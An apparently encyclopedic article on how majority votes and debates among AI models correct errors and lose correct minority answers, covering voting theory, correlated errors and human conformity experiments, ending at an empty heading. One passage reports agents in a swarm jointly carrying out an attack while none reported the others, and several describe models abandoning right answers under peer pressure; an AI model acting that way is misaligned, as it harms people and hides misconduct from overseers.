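# Majority correction and correct minority dissent in groups of AI models

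## How a majority corrects errors and how it can lose a right answer

A large language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word partly at random. Different models also disagree with one another. Developers make use of this variation by asking the same question several times, or asking several models, and keeping the most common answer. An error in one run is unlikely to recur in the same form in the others, so the majority usually corrects it. Sometimes, though, the majority is wrong, and the vote discards any correct answers from the minority.

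An *ensemble* is a group of models, or several runs of one model, whose answers to the same question are combined into one. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also applies it to systems that pick one model in advance for each question and to systems that merge the models' output piece by piece. A *majority vote* picks the most common answer. When members give more than two different answers, the winner can have fewer than half the votes, but researchers by convention still call it the majority answer, as *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out. When most of the group agrees on a wrong answer, any members with the right answer are the *correct minority*.

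### Ways of pooling answers

The simplest method needs only one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on each question 40 times and kept the most frequent final answer, a method they named *self-consistency*. They suspected that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 percent with a single answer to 74.4 percent. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes self-consistency as the most widely used way to choose among parallel answers.

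More runs generally help, as *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) found across a wide range of tasks. But *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra runs improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones. If a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than any other answer, running it more times makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

Voting across different models relies on the hope that models with different designs make different errors. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a working system of three models that accepts any answer two of them share. Two of the three disagreed with each other on 14.2 percent of the test cases, and a vote can correct errors only where members disagree. Votes can also decide which answers count as right. A panel of three AI judges grades the open answers to one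 60-question test by majority, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Voting in a mixed group can be much better than picking a member at random, but worse than relying on the best member if it is known. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models voted on questions from ten benchmarks. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, the group's most frequent answer was right on 78.1%, and the best member alone scored 84.7%. On at least 6.6% of questions, therefore, the best member was right while the group's answer was wrong or missing. The group's score also depended on the definition of "majority", falling to 72.4% under a stricter rule that left a question unanswered unless more than half the group agreed.

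In *multi-agent debate*, models answer, read one another's answers, and answer again before a final vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67.0 percent for a single copy, 69.0 percent for a plain vote and 81.8 percent for debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, later separated the effects of voting and discussion on seven benchmarks and found that the vote before any discussion accounts for most of the gain.

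### How a right minority disappears

A correct minority can keep its answer to the end of a debate and still be outvoted. Because its answer remains in the record, anyone with the answer key can identify these cases afterward. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, let three models from different companies debate for two rounds, then checked which side was right on every question where the final answers still split two to one. A developer can address this kind of loss by changing how the votes are counted, either by weighting them or by adding a rule that sometimes sets the majority aside.

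A member can also start out right and give in before the vote. *Conformity* means changing an answer towards one that peers gave, after seeing it. The final tally doesn't show this change and may well be unanimous. To detect conformity, a researcher needs each member's answers from before and after the exchange, and to attribute the change to the peers, the researcher must also control what the peers say. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore had a model answer alone, showed it the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. A better way of counting votes doesn't help, because by then every member may give the same answer. Collecting the answers before members read each other's, or making members harder to persuade, might help. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", and that prompts which made them more stubborn produced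 longer debates and better final answers.

Agreeableness can also help agents correct errors. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. One first answers 225, changes its answer to 560 after reading the other's working, and in the next round changes it to 595, which is correct. A method that stopped members from changing their answers would have prevented this correction.

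In other cases the member with the decisive fact never states it. Suppose four agents must choose a supplier. All four have read that supplier A is cheaper and faster, but only one has read that A failed a safety inspection. If that agent talks about price like everyone else, the group picks A without any dissent. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, a situation in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong choice and facts held by single members reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, tested AI models on tasks of this kind. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, describe a version by the AI company Anthropic in which groups from most model families usually chose wrongly, while a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. To detect this loss, a researcher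 has to know which agent held which fact, because a log of votes or a comparison of early and late answers would not show it. Any remedy has to get the missing fact into the conversation.

Many wrong votes include no correct minority. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 responses per question from each of three models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 in only 43 percent of cases.

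### Counting gains and losses

For an individual member, a *harmful revision* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial revision* is a change from a wrong answer to a right one. Qu and colleagues compute the harmful rate over the questions a model first got right, and the beneficial rate over the questions it first got wrong. Because the denominators differ, a model can lose more right answers than it gains even when its beneficial rate is higher. For example, a model might first answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, then, after hearing its peers, change 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and 30 percent of its wrong answers to right ones. It would lose eight right answers and gain six, leaving it with 78.

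For the group's answer, Ma and Zhang use a parallel set of terms. An *override* replaces the majority's answer with another. It is a *rescue* if it corrects an error and a *regression* if it creates one. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing, so:

net change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / questions

He et al. use the same formula and call it "net gain". It also works for debates, with the vote before discussion as the baseline.

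Two rules for overturning a majority vote can have similar net gains even when only one of them spoils right answers. Ma and Zhang had models write programs to solve each problem, ran eight of them, and let the programs overturn the vote when enough of them agreed on a different answer. When at least five of the eight had to agree, they counted 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions (right answers lost) per 100 cases, a net gain of about 2.1 points. When at least six had to agree, rescues fell slightly to 2.59 and regressions fell to zero, a net gain of about 2.6 points.

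The formula also gives every error the same weight. That is reasonable for a maths quiz, but much less so when the group is deciding whether to stop something dangerous, because a missed warning may do far more harm than a false one.

### A hundred questions

In an invented example of the trade-off, three members answer 100 questions. They are unanimously right on 60 and unanimously wrong on 5. They split two to one on the other 35, with the majority right on 25 and the lone member right on 10. The table gives the number of right answers from following the vote, from picking the right answer whenever a member gives it, and from siding with the lone member in every split.

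| Questions | Number | Vote | Perfect chooser | Always the lone member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All three wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two right, one wrong | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 95 | 70 |

An average member of this group scores 80, from the 60 easy questions, two thirds of the 25 that the majority gets right, and one third of the 10 that only one member gets right. The vote scores 85, five points more, because it gains a little over eight points on the 25 and loses a little over three on the 10. Better treatment of dissent could raise the score by up to ten more points, to 95.

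Always siding with the dissenter is a very poor way to recover correct minority answers. It corrects 10 wrong majority answers but overturns 25 right ones, a net loss of 15 points. Real votes show the same ordering. On He and colleagues' questions, the majority was right 74.3 percent of the time. Choosing perfectly between majority and minority would have scored 84.3 percent, and always siding with the minority about 55 percent.

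Protecting dissent helps only if somebody can tell right dissenters from wrong ones fairly well. There are 25 wrong dissenters here and ten right ones, so a checker has to back right dissenters at more than two and a half times the rate of wrong ones to improve the group's results. A checker that backs eight of the right dissenters and eight of the wrong ones gains nothing. A more cautious checker that backs six right dissenters and two wrong ones would raise the group from 85 correct answers to 89.

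A model's confidence has so far been a disappointing signal for a checker to use. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none beat a plain majority vote. The weights almost never changed the winning answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3 percent of the time.

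The perfect chooser's ceiling of 95 applies only to rules that work from the final answers. In two of the five unanimous failures, one member may have started with the right answer and dropped it after reading the others. The final tally would be the same, but a procedure that preserved those two right answers would raise the ceiling to 97.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The questions are how often groups of AI models lose a right answer in these ways, how often their majorities correct errors by comparison, and whether a group can lose fewer right answers without correcting fewer errors. No single kind of study can answer all three.

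Voting theory predicts how often a majority of imperfect members should be right, and how much *correlated errors*, mistakes that members tend to make on the same questions, reduce that figure. The correlation between real models' errors has to be measured. Many of the hypotheses come from experiments on human groups, including the distinction between treating other people's answers as evidence and going along with them under social pressure, but whether a model does either needs its own test. Records of model votes show how often members were outvoted, but they don't capture members who switched to the majority's answer before the vote.

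Staged majorities fill part of that gap. Because the researcher scripts the peers, any change of answer can be attributed to them, but scripted peers often give an answer without reasons. Live debates include the reasons but make it harder to tell what changed each agent's answer. Researchers can use hidden-profile tasks to study facts that never reach the discussion. Tests of alarms replace majority rule with an *alarm threshold*, a smaller number of objections that is enough to stop a case or send it to a human. False alarms then matter, because they stop or escalate cases unnecessarily. In one real incident, a swarm of agents carried out an attack while sharing exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence, as of August 2026, that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. One incident can't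 show how often this happens, but it involved agents carrying out a task rather than answering a quiz.

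## What voting theory predicts about the lone dissenter

Voting theory predicts how often an outvoted member should be right, which provides a baseline for comparing real groups. It starts from the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability, p, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and a very large one is almost always wrong.

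Three voters produce a right majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three voters are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.512) and the probability that exactly two are (0.384). A majority of five such voters is right 94.2 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 98.8 percent. If three voters are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

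### The odds in a two-to-one split

When three voters split over two possible answers, either the pair is right, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or the lone voter is, with probability 3p(1 − p)². The lone voter's share of these cases is:

3p(1 − p)² / [3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p)] = 1 − p

At 80 percent accuracy, the lone voter is right in 20 percent of two-to-one splits. The lone voter and one member of the pair disagree and are equally reliable, so their votes cancel out. That leaves one vote for the majority's answer, which is right with probability p, the accuracy of each voter.

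By the same reasoning, the minority's chance of being right depends only on the margin of votes. Two voters against three are also right 20 percent of the time, while one against four is right about 1.5 percent.

As long as p is above one half, the dissenter is less likely to be right than the majority. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that no other way of combining the votes beats a plain majority when members are equally accurate and err independently. If three such members are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority outvotes a correct dissenter on 9.6 percent of questions. The group can't recover those answers without losing more from the 38.4 percent of questions on which the dissenter is wrong.

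Extra answer options make the dissenter even less likely to be right, because two mistaken voters form a majority only if they choose the same wrong answer. If there are four options and errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones, two mistaken voters agree only a third of the time.

| Three independent voters, each right 80% of the time | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 51.2% |
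| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| One right, two agree on a wrong answer | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| One right, two give different wrong answers | – | 6.4% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Lone voter's chance of being right in a two-to-one split | 20% | 7.6% |

(With four options, the splits also include a few in which the pair and the lone voter are all wrong.)

If the lone dissenter in a real group at this level is right much more often than 8 percent of the time, at least one assumption behind the prediction is wrong. For example, the errors may concentrate on a single tempting option. If all of them fall on that option, the four-option question behaves like a two-option one and the figure returns to 20 percent.

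Another possibility is that some questions are harder for everybody. Suppose three voters are always right on the easy half of a two-option test and right 60 percent of the time on the hard half. Each still averages 80 percent, but they split only on hard questions, where the lone voter is right 40 percent of the time. The majority vote scores 82.4 percent, instead of the 89.6 percent it would score if all the questions were equally hard. The remaining possibility is that the members aren't equally good.

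### When one member is better than the others

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) worked out the best rule for independent voters of unequal accuracy. Each vote gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. The ratio inside the logarithm is the voter's odds of being right. Odds from independent voters multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. A voter who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero.

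Suppose a group has one voter who is right 95 percent of the time and two who are each right 70 percent of the time, and the two disagree with the first. The lone voter's odds of being right are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. The other two have odds of 0.7 to 0.3 each, about 2.33, which multiply to 5.4. The group should therefore follow the lone voter, who is right in about 78 percent of these splits. A plain majority vote in this group is right 88.9 percent of the time, six points worse than following the best member. Two opponents would each need to be right roughly 82 percent of the time to outweigh this expert.

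The weights also depend on the number of options. Ai and colleagues derive a version for K options that multiplies the odds inside the logarithm by K − 1, because two independent voters are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer when there are more wrong answers. The expert still outweighs the pair with four options, by 57 to 49, but with five the pair outweighs the expert by 87 to 76.

A developer seldom knows each model's accuracy on the questions at hand, so Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often each model agrees with the others. If errors are independent, a model that often agrees with the others must often be right. But models that share mistakes also agree often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

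In practice the method gave modest gains. With four fairly strong models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 89.3 percent for the plain vote to 90.4 percent. The best single model scored 91.0 percent. Most of the gain from weighting came from the 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. On those questions, the plain vote was right 17.2 percent of the time and the weighted vote 24.8 percent. Weighting therefore recovered some correct minority answers, but the weighted vote still got about three quarters of these questions wrong.

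### Errors with a common cause

Both the jury theorem and the weights assume independent errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model that drops this assumption. Each member j gets a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

All members share U, which acts like the ease of the question, while ξ_j is member j's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and a member errs when its score falls below a threshold chosen to match its overall error rate. The correlation ρ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the variation in scores is shared. When ρ = 0, the jury theorem applies again.

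Adding members averages out the private luck but leaves U untouched. When U is low enough, every member is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger group only becomes more certain to get that question wrong. For members of accuracy α, the error rate of an unlimited group settles at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. With members at 80 percent, this floor is 3.0 percent when ρ is 0.2, 12.8 percent when ρ is 0.55, and 18.8 percent when ρ is 0.9. In the last case even an infinite number of members barely improves on one.

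In the same model, with three members at 80 percent accuracy and ρ at 0.55, the vote is right 83.4 percent of the time, down from 89.6 percent without correlation. The lone dissenter is right in 34 percent of splits, up from 20 percent, but the majority is still right nearly twice as often. Correlation makes agreement less informative, though it doesn't by itself make the dissenter more likely to be right than the majority.

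An air accident shows how a common cause can make faulty readings look reliable. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 on a check flight, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, which determines when it will stall. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without protecting the sensors. Water got into two sensors, froze at cruising altitude and jammed them at about 4 degrees, within half a degree of each other.

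According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, the crew then deliberately slowed down to test the automatic stall protections, which never came on. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning, but the crew lost control of the aircraft. The investigators, as quoted in a case study by James Albright, found that the two matching blockages disabled the protections and that the monitoring system did not warn the crew about the blockages. The quoted findings do not describe the third sensor being outvoted. The accident is therefore good evidence that one careless rinse can make two instruments agree on a wrong reading, but weaker evidence about outvoted minorities.

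### How correlated real models are

Researchers measure shared error in several ways, and the figures aren't interchangeable. Turkmen and colleagues estimated ρ itself. Across 12 models answering medical exam questions recast as yes-or-no questions, it averaged 0.55. It was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for pairs from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for pairs from different families. The average was 0.90 for judging whether film reviews were positive, a task on which every model scored above 90 percent. To check the fit on the medical questions, they simulated errors from their statistical model, and the number of models wrong at once closely matched the real data.

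A simpler measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) computed it from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on a set where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Replacing the one third in the four-option example above with 60 percent, and changing nothing else, raises the lone voter's chance from about 8 percent to about 13 percent.

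Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though there is no publicly known link between them. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore not produce independent votes.

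In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to voting. They drew 25 answers from each of five open models and pooled the 125 votes on yes-or-no questions, including general knowledge, common sense and forecasts. None of five voting rules consistently beat a single answer from one model. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, the individual models were right only about 10 to 28 percent of the time. Under the jury theorem, majority voting makes a group less accurate when its members err independently and are right less than half the time. If five such models, each 20 percent accurate, split three to two, the two would be right 80 percent of the time. The exam result is weak evidence about ordinary use, however, because the exam's makers deliberately kept questions that leading models failed, and only 35 of them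 suited the experiment.

Two models can agree even when neither has any evidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared training data, the usual explanation for shared mistakes, fully accounts for them. They showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Although the strings gave no reason to prefer any option, some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Some of this agreement could come from a shared bias toward particular letters, which would matter less on questions with real content.

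On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, and the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but 15 independent random guessers on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time. The gap between the vote and the best model is more informative, because it shows that a developer could have gained about six points by choosing one model well.

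Voting across models can still work when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers per question from one strong model and used other models' agreement to choose among them. On one benchmark, this method chose a correct answer for 56.7 percent of questions, while the strong model's most frequent answer was correct for 36.7 percent. A formula from voting theory predicted the accuracy of the consensus to within 2.8 points on average across seven benchmarks, but it needed the measured correlation as an input.

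Choosing members for their differences helps a little too. Turkmen and colleagues picked models one at a time, each for the information it added to those already chosen. Their best group, of five models, got 16.3 percent of the medical questions wrong, against 17.0 percent for groups chosen by accuracy alone. Pursuing variety without regard to accuracy hurt the results, because it brought in weak models early.

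### Answers that are more popular than expected

If votes alone can't identify a correct minority, votes combined with predictions of the vote might. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it comes second. They called that answer *surprisingly popular*.

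The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It isn't; Harrisburg is.) In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' worked version, 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent of others to do the same. The 20 percent who know better say no, but they realise that the mistake is common and expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent

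"Yes" gets 80 percent, which is less than predicted, and "no" gets 20 percent when people predicted 8, so the rule picks "no". It works here because the dissenters know the right answer and also expect the majority to make a mistake that the majority doesn't know it is making. If the dissenters had guessed, or hadn't expected that mistake, there would be no such gap between the actual and predicted votes.

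An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, does not predict how other classifiers will answer. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) therefore trained extra models to predict how many other classifiers would agree with each one, and applied the rule to those predictions. They also trained a model to recognise directly when the majority is wrong. On a range of real datasets, they could improve on always trusting the majority. The direct method needs past cases with known answers, however, so it does not rely on votes alone.

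For language models, Ai and colleagues took the predictions from the record of their answers, using how often each other model gives the same answer as a given model. They then proved that if models err independently and do better than chance, the right answer on average has a smaller lead under the surprisingly popular rule than under a plain vote. A model that gives the right answer also raises the expected support for that answer, which makes its actual support less surprising.

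A proposed variant computes expected support as if each model had given the answers it didn't give. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the four stronger models. In UltraFeedback, models choose the better of two chatbot replies. In ARMMAN, they predict whether women enrolled in an Indian maternal health phone programme will listen to their next message.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
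|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Plain vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Variant with the answers not given | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Vote with estimated weights | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |

Across 16 groups of four models, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than the plain vote in all 16 on MMLU and in 12 on ARMMAN, where it trailed by as much as 13 points. On UltraFeedback it did better in 15 of 16, which the proof does not predict, possibly because four voters with two options often tie. The plain vote then picks at random, and any rule with a little information can do better. The variant beat the plain vote in 46 of the 48 comparisons, though often by a point or less.

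Denisov-Blanch and colleagues stayed closer to the original idea and asked the models to predict how other models would vote. The models did this well, and much better than they judged whether their own answers were right. But the rule needs a minority that both knows the right answer and foresees the majority's mistake, and the researchers seldom found one. The rule did not consistently improve results across their four sets of questions. Their paper contradicts itself on the 35 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the main text the rule points away from the correct answers, but in an appendix it produces large gains.

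### When members read one another's answers

All these rules take the votes as given. In a debate, the votes can change before anyone counts them. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) worked out conditions under which the majority takes over. In their model, an agent uses the question and its peers' answers to infer an underlying concept, roughly an idea of what the question is about and what is true. It then writes an answer that fits the concept. Estornell and Liu assume that once the concept is fixed, neither the question nor the peers' answers further influence what the agent writes.

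The agent therefore judges a concept by multiplying together how well it fits the question and how well it fits each peer's answer. Suppose the question alone favours the right concept by 10 to 1, but each peer's answer is twice as likely under a wrong one. The right concept is still ahead by 10 to 8 after three such answers, but it is behind by 10 to 16 after four and by 10 to 64 after six. As more peers point the same way, the agent becomes almost certain to answer from their concept, whether or not it is true. Estornell and Liu call this a tyranny of the majority. They also show that a debate among very similar models can settle on the majority's opinion, including a misconception the models learned from the same training data.

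The multiplication counts every repeated answer as new evidence. That would be reasonable for independent peers, but six copies of one model may all have made the same mistake. In Choi and colleagues' less pessimistic model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from round to round.

Experiments have to determine which description fits a given system. The formulas depend on the correlation, and measured values range from about 0.4 to 0.90 depending on the models and the task, so a developer has to measure it on the models and questions in use. How strongly the peers influence an agent is also an assumption. An agent that counted six identical answers as one piece of evidence would still favour the right concept by 10 to 2 and would keep its answer.

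## Experiments on human groups: conformity, groupthink and minority influence

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have measured how strongly other people's opinions sway a person's judgement. In the most famous experiments, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch seated one student in a group of seven to nine in which everyone else was secretly working for him (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 1956). Everyone said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the student answered last but one. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The mistake was easy to see, and students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

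Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8 percent of the time in those 12 rounds. Of these subjects, 29 never gave a wrong answer and 35 gave eight or more, including six who were wrong all 12 times. Three quarters of the subjects gave way at least once, but nearly two thirds of the answers were right. Textbooks have not given these two results balanced coverage. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Richard Griggs found that textbook coverage of the experiment has become more misleading over the years.

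In the other six rounds the majority was right, and subjects made three errors in 738 answers, compared with six in 222 for students working alone. A right majority may have prevented a few slips, but the task was so easy that people hardly ever needed help. Asch's design therefore measures the harm a wrong majority does but provides very little evidence about the benefit of a right one.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated Asch's conformity experiment with 202 usable subjects at the University of Bern, each facing five accomplices. When the majority was wrong, 33 percent of subjects' answers were wrong without payment for accuracy, and 25 percent were wrong when subjects earned one Swiss franc for each right answer. The same students then answered yes-or-no questions about politics. 72 percent of them said that trade unions should have more power when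 the accomplices said so, compared with 29 percent when the accomplices said the opposite. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them conform less. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman had subjects identify people they had seen, alongside two accomplices who gave wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't tell what it is has more reason to copy the others.

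### What one ally does

Asch also varied the size of the majority in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Subjects facing one opponent were wrong 3.6 percent of the time. With two opponents the figure was 13.6 percent, with three it was 31.8 percent, and with larger groups, of up to 15, it stayed between about 31 and 37 percent. Asch's subjects behaved more as if opponents after the third added no new evidence, which doesn't fit the model of debate by Estornell and Liu, in which every additional peer counts as new evidence and the majority's pull keeps growing.

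When one other person in the room gave the right answers, subjects facing a large majority erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. They liked this partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they answered independently.

An ally reduced errors even when the ally was also wrong. When an accomplice chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice, errors fell to 9 percent. When the accomplice's wrong answer was closer to correct than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third, and subjects who did err tended to make the smaller mistake.

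In another version of Asch's experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he was on their side, 18 of 27 subjects never gave way. Once he changed sides, the subjects erred about as often as people who had never had an ally. When he instead left the room for an announced appointment with the dean, errors rose less. In a debate between AI models, the analogous case is a second dissenter who gives in during round one and leaves the other alone in round two. Asch's result doesn't show whether a model would respond the same way, but it is a reason to record which model changed its answer first.

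### Evidence and approval

In interviews, Asch's subjects gave very different reasons for the same wrong answer. Some soon concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some went along to avoid spoiling the results. Others went along even though they suspected that the group was following its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion. The independent subjects varied too. A few came to believe that the majority was right but kept dissenting because they thought it was their job to report what they saw.

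Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these reasons the names that psychologists still use. *Informational influence* is accepting what other people say as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* is conforming to what other people expect, for example to avoid ridicule. According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Someone who goes along for approval may comply in public without changing their opinion.

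To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard changed the setting of Asch's task. Some of their subjects, all students at New York University, sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's choices. Others also sat behind partitions but competed for a prize of theatre tickets, which would go to the five groups, out of 20, with the fewest errors. Some subjects wrote down their answer before they learned the others'. The table gives the average number of errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24.

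| Setting | Nothing written first | Wrote on unsigned paper | Wrote on signed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | – | – |

Anonymity removed only a small part of the effect. Some subjects didn't realise that nobody could identify their answers, so better partitions might have reduced the effect further. Deutsch and Gerard attributed most of the remaining effect to informational influence, because the others were looking at the same lines and had every reason to answer honestly.

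The prize more than doubled the errors, even though a wrong answer could only hurt the group's chances of winning it. Seven of the 15 subjects in that condition mentioned feeling obligated to the others, while nobody did in the anonymous condition without a prize. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that belonging to a group, even one as artificial as this, greatly increases normative influence. Another possible explanation is that the prize gave subjects a reason to think the others were trying hard, which would make the others' answers better evidence.

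Subjects who first wrote down their answer made roughly two thirds to three quarters fewer errors, even when they threw the paper away afterwards. The effect was weaker when they wrote on a pad that erased the answer as soon as they lifted its cover, with 3.90 errors against 5.92. Each condition had only 11 to 15 people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The majority was wrong whenever it disagreed with what the subject saw, so keeping the first answer was always right. In an ordinary group, writing an answer first would also lead people to keep wrong answers, which this experiment couldn't detect.

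Asch let 14 subjects write their answers while the majority spoke aloud. The subjects' error rate was 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate. All but one still assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheet with the group's answers, so their answers weren't fully private.

### Minorities that move majorities

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by putting the accomplices in the minority (described in *Minority Influence*, Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016). Four participants and two accomplices named the colour of slides that were all blue but varied in brightness. When the accomplices called every slide green, the participants said "green" 8.42 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent in a control group. When the accomplices said "green" in only two thirds of the rounds, the participants said it 1.25 percent of the time, which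 was statistically indistinguishable from the control group.

A consistent minority can therefore move people, though not far. A later experiment by Moscovici and Lage, in 1976, allows a direct comparison with majorities on the same task:

| Accomplices | "Green" answers from participants |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.22% |
| Two of six, inconsistent | 0.75% |
| Two of six, consistent | 10.07% |
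| Four of six, inconsistent | 12.07% |
| Four of six, consistent | 40.16% |

A consistent majority had about four times the effect of a consistent minority, and even an inconsistent majority had slightly more effect. Participants then sorted colours between blue and green on their own. Only those who had heard the consistent minority had shifted their boundary, calling more of them green. Moscovici argued from results like this that majorities mostly produce compliance, while minorities make people re-examine the question and sometimes change their minds privately.

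The evidence for that theory's claim about private change is weaker. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested it with afterimages, the colours that people see on a white screen after staring at a coloured slide. An accomplice called blue slides green. Participants who believed that the accomplice belonged to a minority reported a changed afterimage, although they rarely said "green" aloud. But when Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) reran the experiment, an accomplice from a majority changed the reported afterimage as well.

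A minority's persuasiveness apparently depends on more than repetition. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, accomplices who varied their answer with the brightness of the slide drew more "green" answers from participants than accomplices who said "green" every time. The accomplices who varied their answer also seemed more confident and perceptive. In later work by Mugny, minorities that sounded absolute on every point generally won less public agreement than those that held an equally consistent position in a milder tone.

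The minority in Moscovici's experiment called blue slides green, and it influenced people because it did so consistently. It was wrong, unlike Galileo, the suffragettes and the other innovators on whom most accounts of minority influence focus. Consistency is therefore a poor guide for a group that wants to keep correct dissent and discard the rest.

### When one right member carries the group

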